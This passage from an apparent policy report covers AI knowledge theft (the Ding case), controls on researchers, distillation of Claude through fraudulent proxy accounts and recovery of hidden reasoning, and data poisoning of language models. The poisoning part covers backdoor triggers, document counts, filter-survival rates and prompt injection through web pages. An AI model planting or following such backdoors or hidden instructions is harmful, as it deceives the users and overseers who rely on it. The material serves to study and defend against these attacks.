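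Google detected a new upload that month and questioned Ding, who signed a statement saying he had deleted everything. The company discovered the earlier uploads only around 29 December, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload, and Ding had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before the flight. Controls on copying between applications, which RAND includes in ISL3, might have blocked his method.

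Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade-secret theft, according to The Wire China. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Trade-secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years, but prosecutors must also prove that the accused intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government.

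At the trial, the government's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a machine that had taken Google more than ten years to build, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*. To show a link with the Chinese state, prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called the verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

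On 20 August, less than seven months after the verdict, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but upheld the theft convictions. The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China had government ties or that Ding meant to give secrets to officials. At most, the evidence suggested that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

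On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also fined him $2,500, according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), or $25,000, according to Business Today (2026). Ding has since appealed against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

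The State Department continued to treat the theft as a national security matter. On 19 October it imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four Chinese investment entities, as IANS reported in *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026). It used a law against significant theft of American trade secrets, so it did not have to show that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that China strongly opposed the sanctions.

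The case shows that criminal law can do little once knowledge has left a company, because a court can punish the thief but can't make anyone forget a design. Prosecutors also find it hard to prove a link to a government when the person who gains is an entrepreneur hoping to win government business. Several states therefore try to control researchers before a theft occurs.

### Controls in China

China controls its AI researchers mainly by restricting their travel. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that private AI companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. The practice was first reported at DeepSeek, after its R1 model drew worldwide attention in early 2025. The companies justify it by saying the researchers may have access to state or commercial secrets, and they present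 it sometimes as their own policy and sometimes as government guidance.

Bloomberg reported that people working on strategically important AI projects in China also need official permission to leave the country, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission*. The Decoder's article names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, so they do not confirm each other.

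In 2025, Chinese officials warned leading AI entrepreneurs against visiting the United States. They reportedly worried that researchers might leak information, that American companies might acquire valuable technology, and that American authorities might detain executives as bargaining chips. China has also reportedly barred executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country, and it blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the company, which would have given Meta both the technology and the team that understood it.

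The passport policy works as an informal exit ban that no court can review. Because it is informal, officials can apply it quickly and change it without amending a law, but researchers have no clear way to learn whether it covers them or when it will end. Enforcement will become harder as the number of people affected grows from a few DeepSeek employees to several thousand researchers.

### Controls in the United States and Taiwan

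The United States mainly controls what foreigners may learn. Under the Export Administration Regulations, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States makes a "deemed export" to that person's country. Describing the technology in conversation or letting the person inspect a design can count as a release. If the technology would need a licence to go to China, an engineer in California may need the same licence before explaining it to a Chinese colleague. The rule does not cover releases to US permanent residents, published information, or basic research that scientists intend to publish.

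Deemed-export rules suit chip designs better than AI research. Officials can list chip-making equipment by its technical properties, but it is hard to list a training idea that nobody outside the company has heard of. The rules also do not address Americans who sell secrets. The June 2026 order went further by restricting use of the product itself, barring foreign nationals, including foreign staff, from two Anthropic models.

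Other American controls apply to entry and employment. In May 2020 President Trump suspended entry for Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that supported China's policy of sharing civilian technology with its military. An October 2022 rule required Americans to get a licence for some work that supports advanced chip production in China. The government requires security clearances for classified work, but private developers mostly vet their own staff.

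In 2022 Taiwan amended its National Security Act to create a crime of economic espionage involving "national core key technologies", punishable by 5 to 12 years in prison. It also amended its law on relations with mainland China to require people who work on such technologies with substantial government funding to get official approval before travelling to the mainland. The requirement normally continues for three years after they leave the job, and violators face fines of NT$2 million to NT$10 million (roughly $60,000 to $300,000). Taiwan has published a list of the protected technologies, which includes advanced chip-making processes.

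Taiwan's travel rule is narrower than China's reported practice. It covers one destination, applies only to government-funded work, and sets out a penalty in advance, so researchers can learn the restrictions and the penalty before accepting a grant. But it doesn't cover engineers on projects without government money, who may know equally valuable secrets.

### Do the controls drive talent away?

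A country can lose research knowledge through theft or by driving away the people who have it. Lohn argued in his testimony that American policies had repelled foreign researchers and so helped China recruit them. China has used rewards, such as the Thousand Talents Program, and coercion to bring experts home. Lohn wanted the United States to respond with more visas, more foreign students and a more welcoming climate, because it has a good record of keeping the talented people who come.

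The Ding case gives this argument some support. In April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The surviving convictions confirm that the theft was real, but a Chinese engineer who has stolen nothing might reasonably conclude from the remark that an ordinary dispute with an employer could lead to an espionage charge.

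The Next Web reports that the movement of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, but this figure can't show how much of the fall is due to security policy. Most of that period came before the reported Chinese passport controls, and the pandemic, visa rules and better jobs elsewhere could all have contributed.

China's controls carry a similar risk. They can keep researchers already in the country, but a Chinese scientist in California who is considering a job in Beijing now has to wonder whether they could leave again. The controls also cut researchers off from foreign colleagues, although international collaboration has been a strength of Chinese academic AI research. China may accept these losses because it trains so many researchers of its own. The United States depends more on researchers born abroad, so driving them away would probably harm it more.

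There is still a good case for controlling people with access to the most valuable secrets. A developer that ignores foreign recruitment leaves open the route to theft that RAND's experts feared most. But nationality is a poor guide to who will steal secrets. Google's restrictions on staff travelling to China did not stop Ding, who was finally exposed by a suspicious upload and a public appearance as the head of another company. Checks for such conduct can apply to everyone with access to a secret, including citizens who might sell it.

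Controls should also end when the knowledge loses its value. If progress continued at its 2012 to 2023 pace, the computing power needed for a given result would fall more than twentyfold in three years, and much of what a departing AI researcher knew would be out of date. Chip-making experience probably stays useful longer, so Taiwan's three-year rule is easier to defend for a process engineer than for someone who trains language models.

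## Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. A company can use this method to acquire some of a rival model's abilities without stealing the model's weights or recruiting its developers.

### How the student learns

The distiller starts by choosing prompts that call for the ability it wants to copy. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a typical example, a request to act as an expert data analyst and support every finding with complete reasoning. One such request looks harmless, but a campaign sends variations of it tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

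The distiller then saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning trace, the working a model writes out before its final answer. A trace shows the student how to solve a hard problem, not just the result. Developers often withhold the full trace, so distillers look for other ways to get it. DeepSeek, for example, prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

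Training comes last. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then choosing one. Let *c* be the prompt and the answer so far, *p*(*v* | *c*) the probability that the teacher gives to token *v*, and *q*(*v* | *c*) the probability that the student gives to it. A distiller who can see the teacher's probabilities adjusts the student to make the following sum over all tokens *v* as small as possible, at every position in every answer:

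−Σ *p*(*v* | *c*) log *q*(*v* | *c*)

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. A distiller who sees only text knows which token *w* the teacher chose but not how likely the alternatives were, and so minimises a simpler quantity:

−log *q*(*w* | *c*)

Developers use this second formula when they train a model on human writing, too. The distiller just replaces the human text with the teacher's.

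Suppose the teacher gives "fell" a probability of 60 per cent, "dropped" 30 per cent and "declined" 10 per cent. With the first formula, the student gets all three numbers at once. With the second, it gets only one word, so it must see many similar choices to learn the proportions. An estimate of the 60 per cent from 100 samples would typically be off by about 5 percentage points. With enough answers, both formulas move the student towards the same probabilities, but learning from text takes longer.

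Sokhansanj (2026) explains in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that distillation traditionally often meant training a student model on a teacher model's token probabilities. The word now also covers training on the teacher's text alone and using the teacher as a judge. When the teacher is a judge, it grades several answers from the student, and reinforcement learning makes the student more likely to write answers like the best ones. Sokhansanj saw no evidence that Chinese distillers had obtained token probabilities, so their campaigns seem to depend on text and grades.

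### What transfers

Distillation best transfers skills visible in the text, such as coding, data analysis, logical reasoning and the use of software tools. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes experiments in which distillation greatly improved these skills with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. The company also found that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning, which improves performance on nearly every task. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these conclusions and summarises the experiments in only a few sentences.

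Distillation does not give the student's developer the teacher's weights, code or training methods. The developer still needs a capable model to start from and the chips to train it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think-tank paper, says that a teacher's answers can interact unpredictably with the student's earlier training and don't always improve the student. The paper also expresses doubt that distillation helps with reinforcement learning. However, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, which suggests that distillation can help somewhat.

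According to Anthropic, the teacher's safeguards do not transfer either. This is plausible because a student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its training examples include refusals. It also cannot learn from filters that run separately from the teacher. The student's developer could add its own safeguards.

### Ordinary distillation and covert campaigns

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Many also learn from their competitors' models. In the *Musk v. Altman* trial, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to at least some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies".

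Covert campaigns differ from this mainly in how the distiller gets access. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so distillers go through proxy services known as "transfer stations". These services open accounts with false identities and fake or stolen credit cards, and resell the access. When Anthropic bans one account, another replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Some proxy operators also save their customers' conversations with American models and sell them to AI developers.

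Most users of these proxy services may have nothing to do with distillation. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology, describes a large and fairly open market in which Chinese developers buy access to Anthropic's models for as little as a tenth of the official price. So using a proxy is weak evidence of a distillation campaign. Anthropic says it also relied on shared payment methods, coordinated timing and data attached to the requests. It says it matched that data to particular DeepSeek researchers and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

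### The September advisory

The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the main official accusation in a joint advisory on distillation, published on 8 September. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development. They also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

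The advisory lists the American models that each company allegedly used, but some entries are hard to reconcile with its claims. It says DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September, months after R1 first appeared. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, which may explain some of these entries, but the list can't show what went into the original R1. The models listed for Moonshot include GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without a false account.

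The agencies say the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that the government directed them.

### What the developers reported

OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions to collect answers, according to Just Security. Mahmood noted in testimony to the same committee that Google and xAI have made similar accusations. Anthropic has published the most detailed counts. The table combines its two reports with a letter it sent to US lawmakers in June, as described by Lawfare.

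| Developer accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | See DeepSeek |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million | See DeepSeek |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | More than 25,000 |
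| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two main groups |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | Not given |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals should not be added. The account counts are also inexact, because some of the accounts Anthropic attributed to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and the electronics company Xiaomi.

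Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own users' requests to Claude, showed the users Claude's replies, and collected the exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Both companies also recovered reasoning that Anthropic had hidden. Claude's replies contained a coded reference to this reasoning, and the companies got Claude to turn the reference back into text in a new session.

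The forwarding was a security failure for China too. A user whom Anthropic judged to be linked to the Chinese military thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi and uploaded footage of one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The footage went to an American company. DeepSeek likewise passed on working passwords for a Russian government database.

### How much text the campaigns obtained

The table compares the amount of data a campaign can supply with the amount used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. DeepSeek reported pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Anthropic counts exchanges rather than tokens, so the table assumes either 1,000 tokens per exchange, for a fairly long answer, or 10,000, for a long piece of coding work.

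| Exchanges | At 1,000 tokens each | At 10,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 16 million (three firms, February report) | 16 billion tokens, 0.1% of V3's pretraining text | 160 billion, 1.1% |
| 12.1 million (DeepSeek, July) | 12 billion, 0.1% | 121 billion, 0.8% |
| 151 million (Alibaba, May to July) | 151 billion, 1% | 1.5 trillion, 10% |

Even the largest distillation campaign could not replace pretraining, which gives a model most of its general knowledge. This is evidence against the claim in a War on the Rocks article that distillation lets Chinese firms replace the expensive, data-heavy phase of building a model with cheaper imitation.

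The later stages of training need far fewer examples. In early 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass much of R1's reasoning skill on to smaller models. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are nearly 190 times as many. A campaign of this size could supply more than enough material to teach an already capable model to reason, write code and use tools. The 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the 800,000, but they could still have been useful for teaching a narrow skill or for grading.

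### The argument that this is theft and a threat

American developers and their supporters combine several claims, which can be set out as one argument:

1. American developers spend enormous sums to give their models these abilities. IAPS cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic alone have spent over $18 billion on computing for research and development since 2024.
2. Chinese companies copy the abilities without permission, through fraud.
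3. What they copy belongs to the American developers, so the copying is theft.
4. The copying brings Chinese models closer to American ones and so undermines US controls on chip exports.
5. The copied abilities reach China's military and security services without the original safeguards, and reach everyone else if the Chinese company publishes the weights.

The costs are real, and the fraud is too if Anthropic's account is accurate, but the ownership claim is much weaker. Sokhansanj points out that copyright does not protect text written by an AI system without enough human authorship, and that a distiller does not copy the developer's software. Patents are also a poor fit, because copying a model's answers does not by itself use a patented method.

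Trade-secret law offers developers a better argument. Ordinary answers are hardly secret, since anyone with an account can get them. One American appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass copying of insurance quotes from a website, but that case involved a company's private database and alleged copying of its code. In July, Sokhansanj accepted that hidden reasoning traces would change the analysis, but saw no evidence that distillers had obtained any. Anthropic reported such evidence in September. Its case is now stronger for these traces, because it tried to keep them secret and the distillers deliberately got around its controls. This reasoning does not cover the many exchanges in which Claude simply answered a question.

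Breaking a provider's terms of use is not espionage either. To convict someone of economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the person stole a trade secret and meant or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of this crime in January 2026, but the judge acquitted him of it in August for lack of proof that he meant or knew this. Showing that a government probably knew what a company was doing doesn't prove what the company intended. The main American law against hacking generally doesn't cover ordinary breaches of terms, under a 2021 Supreme Court ruling. But Sokhansanj thinks it could apply to people who return with false accounts after a provider has cut them off. An appeals court has upheld hacking convictions of defendants who used other people's credentials to get records from a public website. Prosecutors would therefore have an easier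 case against people for using false accounts and stolen access keys than for the distillation itself.

A Chinese model with copied cyber skills could be dangerous even if the copying was legal, so the security claim does not depend on who owns the answers. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, warns that each generation of distilled models gives China lasting gains just as AI may begin to speed up its own development. Sokhansanj replies that nobody yet knows how much distillation adds to dangerous abilities, or whether open-weight models already offer the same help. Sokhansanj wants a US government institute to run tests to answer both questions before Congress adds restrictions. Anthropic's experiments address the first question, but an independent test would be more convincing.

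### Beijing's reply and American practice

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusations "pure slander", according to Lawfare. TechRadar reported that the embassy also told reporters China "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

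Chinese state media have responded in more detail. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a common industry technique and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that distillation is common, as Musk's testimony shows, but that does not answer the allegations about false accounts and secretly forwarded requests, the most damaging part of Anthropic's case.

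Some American critics also think the developers are being inconsistent. Sokhansanj notes that they trained their models on the "commons of human knowledge", used other people's open-source software and published research, and improve their products with their users' data. New rights over a model's answers would let them keep learning from everyone else while preventing others from learning from them. This inconsistency is a good reason not to create such rights, but it does not excuse using stolen credit cards and has little bearing on whether a distilled model is dangerous.

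### Countermeasures

Developers look for unusual patterns, such as new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits or many accounts that send nearly identical requests. They ban the accounts, check some customers' identities more strictly, hide reasoning traces and exchange warnings with other companies. Anthropic is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

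The September advisory recommends that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that this would degrade service for people the company has proved nothing against. A wrongly suspected customer might rely on a worse answer and never learn that the company had altered it. If the company banned the account instead, the customer would at least know something was wrong, but so would a real distiller, who could then switch accounts.

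The US government has mostly relied on information and diplomacy. In an April memo, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that foreign companies could release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). He also promised that the government would share information with American developers and help them coordinate, as ASIS International reported. The State Department told its diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing. In April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would provide for sanctions but had not become law when Sokhansanj wrote in July.

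Distillers have adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Alibaba moved to a second group of accounts after Anthropic banned the first. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that no one can enforce a complete ban, because even a legitimate customer can turn saved answers into training data. Developers can still make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive.

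### How much of China's progress depends on it

Anthropic says that Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. The War on the Rocks article calls distillation a major driver of those advances and cites a public leaderboard on which the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent. But part of that period came before the earliest campaigns in the September advisory, which date from late 2024, and better algorithms could also have narrowed the gap.

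Sokhansanj used DeepSeek as a counterexample because it was among China's strongest developers even though Anthropic had reported only 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic later counted 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks of July, which weakens the example but doesn't refute it for the models DeepSeek had already released by then.

The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (November 2026) gives the most direct estimate. It reports that DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models, and that the gap could grow to nine months if they lost all access for distillation. By those figures, distillation is worth three to six months to DeepSeek. That would matter a great deal in a close race, but most of the company's ability would still come from its own work and other sources.

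According to the same article, OpenAI's and Anthropic's defences have delayed Z.AI's GLM-5.5, which the company had planned to release in November. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies that use large groups of chips in foreign data centres, and it could delay the model until 2027. The article gives no source for either the delay or DeepSeek's estimate. Any further slowdown will be hard to attribute to a single cause, because Chinese developers are now losing access to chips and American models at the same time.

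## Manipulation of data and models

Unlike a company that distils a rival's model and wants it to work well, some attackers want a model to fail, or to serve their own purposes, while its owner continues to trust it. They can attack at any stage, from the collection of training data to everyday use.

### Four ways to corrupt a system

| Method | Stage | What the attacker changes | Who could do it |
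|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Before or during training | Some of the text or examples that the model learns from | Anyone who can publish where developers collect data |
| Backdoor in the weights | During training, or afterwards in a finished model | The model's response to a particular input, called the trigger | A data poisoner, an insider, or someone who alters an open-weight model and republishes it |
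| Supply-chain tampering | Whenever data, software or models pass between organisations | A dataset, program or model file before the recipient uses it | A dishonest supplier, or an intruder at an honest one |
| Hostile instructions | In use, after training | Web pages, emails or files that the model reads while it works | Anyone whose text reaches the model |

Data poisoning is one way to create a backdoor in a model. The model then behaves normally until a trigger appears, so ordinary tests usually miss the backdoor. Poisoning can also have effects that need no trigger, such as a general bias towards one country's claims. Supply-chain tampering can spread either problem, because a company that builds on a compromised model may pass the fault on to its customers.

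Hostile instructions can manipulate a language model without changing its weights. The model receives its user's request and the web page it has to summarise as a single stream of text, so it may follow a command hidden in the page. False information can work in a similar way. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an experiment on models that search a collection of documents before they answer. Adding five malicious documents for each targeted question made the attack succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. The system's owner can stop the attack by deleting the documents, but removing a backdoor from the weights may require retraining the model.

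### The 250-document study

The figure of 250 planted documents that Lohn cited in his testimony comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

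The poisoned documents trained the models to write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder to predict token by token, and counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

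Smaller experiments gave similar results for other backdoors. In one, the trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. In another, the researchers poisoned the examples used for fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so that the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how well a given number of poisoned examples worked.

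Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that commercial models receive, and that they studied only simple behaviours. More complex behaviours might need more poisoned data. The language-switching backdoor slowly weakened when they continued to train a model on clean text. Their largest model was far smaller than current models such as Kimi K3.

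### Why a fixed number is worse than a fixed share

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. If the data contain *D* tokens and a poisoned document contains *L* tokens on average, a share *s* requires this many documents:

*N* = *sD* / *L*

The attacker's work then grows in proportion to the training data. The table compares this assumption with a fixed number of 250 poisoned documents, using the study's average of 1,680 tokens per document.

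| Training text | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600-million-weight model) | About 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 260 billion tokens (13-billion-weight model) | About 155,000 | 0.00016% |
| 14.8 trillion tokens (DeepSeek V3) | About 8.8 million | 0.000003% |

The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the sizes that Souly and colleagues tested. Under the old assumption, developers made poisoning harder each time they enlarged their training data. If the number of poisoned documents needed is fixed, enlarging the data gives no protection and may help the attacker, because developers usually do it by collecting from more places where an attacker can publish. Filters must also be nearly perfect. If a filter catches 99 per cent of the poison, an attacker who plants 25,000 documents still gets 250 through.

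Dilution does still help against an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on text that contained different shares of random poison and measured their perplexity on clean text. If *ε* is the poisoned share, the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed this rule:

*P*(poisoned) / *P*(clean) − 1 ≈ *Cε*^*a*

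Here *C* and *a* are constants for a given model at a given point in its training. Cutting the poisoned share by a factor of ten divides the damage by 10^*a*. Simple theories predict that *a* equals 2, but the measured values were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time. In each case, more clean data reduced the damage. A developer can therefore dilute general vandalism, but should not rely on dilution to remove a targeted backdoor.

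### Getting poison into the training data

Not every document on the web becomes training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted public comment would reach a model. The study examined about 182,000 web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and simulated the attack without posting anything on real sites.

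They found comments on 3.4 per cent of the pages. When they replaced those comments with poison, 71.9 per cent of it survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives the chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

An attacker would therefore need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They may overestimate the attacker's chances, because websites can have bot defences that do not show up in an archived page. The estimate also depends on one set of published filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

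Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before they train on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the kind of gibberish used in the 250-document study but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Plausible false claims may therefore be more likely than gibberish to end up in the training data. Graf and colleagues also warn that attackers could more easily saturate the web in languages with little online text, a particular concern for countries building models in their own languages.

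### Whether poison survives later training

Further training on clean data sometimes removes the effect of poisoned pretraining data. Graf and colleagues planted comments that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When these comments made up 0.1 per cent of the text, the largest model's preference for the favoured company rose from 52.5 to 71.5 per cent. After fine-tuning on clean data, its preference was only 2.6 percentage points above that of an unpoisoned model. The smallest model kept more of the bias, at 7.4 points.

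Training on clean data can also deactivate a backdoor. In an experiment reported in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), about 90 poisoned examples during fine-tuning were enough to create a backdoor that worked over 90 per cent of the time. A later round of clean training, in which the model learned to prefer better answers to worse ones, deactivated it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with backdoors planted earlier, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, an agent could run a command that gave an attacker control of the user's machine. Each agent attempted every task 32 times, and the researchers counted the attack as successful if any attempt was harmful. When 0.1 per cent of the pretraining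 text was poisoned and the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's work, the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of tasks for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest, which had 4 billion weights.

Clean training after the agent had learned its basic format barely changed the largest model's result. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability and almost never ran the command without the trigger. A likely reason the result differs from the Boeing experiment is that clean training often gives a model a chance to unlearn a general preference, but rarely contains the trigger that would expose a backdoor.

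This attack needed far more than 250 documents. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, 0.1 per cent of the text corresponds to about 500,000 short documents. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, the attack worked on only 1.4 per cent of tasks. The models were small, and nobody knows whether the increase with size continues to frontier models. Because filters may miss poison that reads like ordinary prose, Hu and colleagues favour checks on what an agent does. For example, a developer can confine the agent to a restricted part of the computer or require a person to approve risky commands.

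### Corruption compared with theft

Hidden corruption can do more harm than theft when people act on a model's answers without checking them. *Diane Staheli Testimony* (Staheli, 2026), given to a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a hypothetical attacker who plants plausible blog posts and forum threads on sites that an organisation is likely to use for training data. The posts give a false definition of a particular term.

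Suppose the organisation is an intelligence agency and the term is the name of a new mobile missile launcher, which the planted posts describe as a bridge-laying vehicle. The agency uses its model to sort thousands of intercepted messages, and the model files every mention of the launcher under engineering equipment. Analysts then underestimate the number of launchers, and commanders base their plans on that estimate. General tests of the model do not reveal the error because they do not mention the launcher.

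If a foreign service had stolen the model instead, the agency would have lost exclusive use of it, but its own copy would still sort the messages correctly. The corrupted model misleads the agency until someone notices the problem, and the agency must then recheck every report that relied on the model.

However, poisoning is less dependable for the attacker than theft. The attacker may never learn whether the false definition reached the model, and analysts with satellite photographs may notice the contradiction.

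### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence models through their data is Russian. In February 2024 the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda in several languages, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a European language model. The network, now usually called Pravda, published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day.

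The network produces no original content. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that it republishes material from sources such as Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February 2025 another group, the American Sunlight Project, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. Researchers call this tactic "LLM grooming".

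NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in March 2025 and reported that they repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each one several times. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) referred to a Pravda website. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

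Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it. They attribute their own results to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. Almost all references to Pravda appeared in answers to questions about obscure details that closely matched Pravda stories. On widely reported subjects, the chatbots had better sources to use.

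The lower figure is better documented, but it comes from a small test in English on a single day. Data voids and deliberate manipulation can also occur together, because a propagandist can find or invent a subject that reliable media don't cover and then fill the gap. These chatbots can also search the web before they answer. Neither test separated what a model had learned in training from what it had just found online, so neither shows that the network changed any model's weights.

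EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against Russian disinformation, calls Russia's efforts to influence AI systems "a major global security threat". The effects measured so far are much smaller than that phrase implies. TildeOpen's developers still removed the network's sites from their training data, along with other domains under EU sanctions. This precaution takes little effort if a developer knows which sites to exclude.

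### Influence without a saboteur

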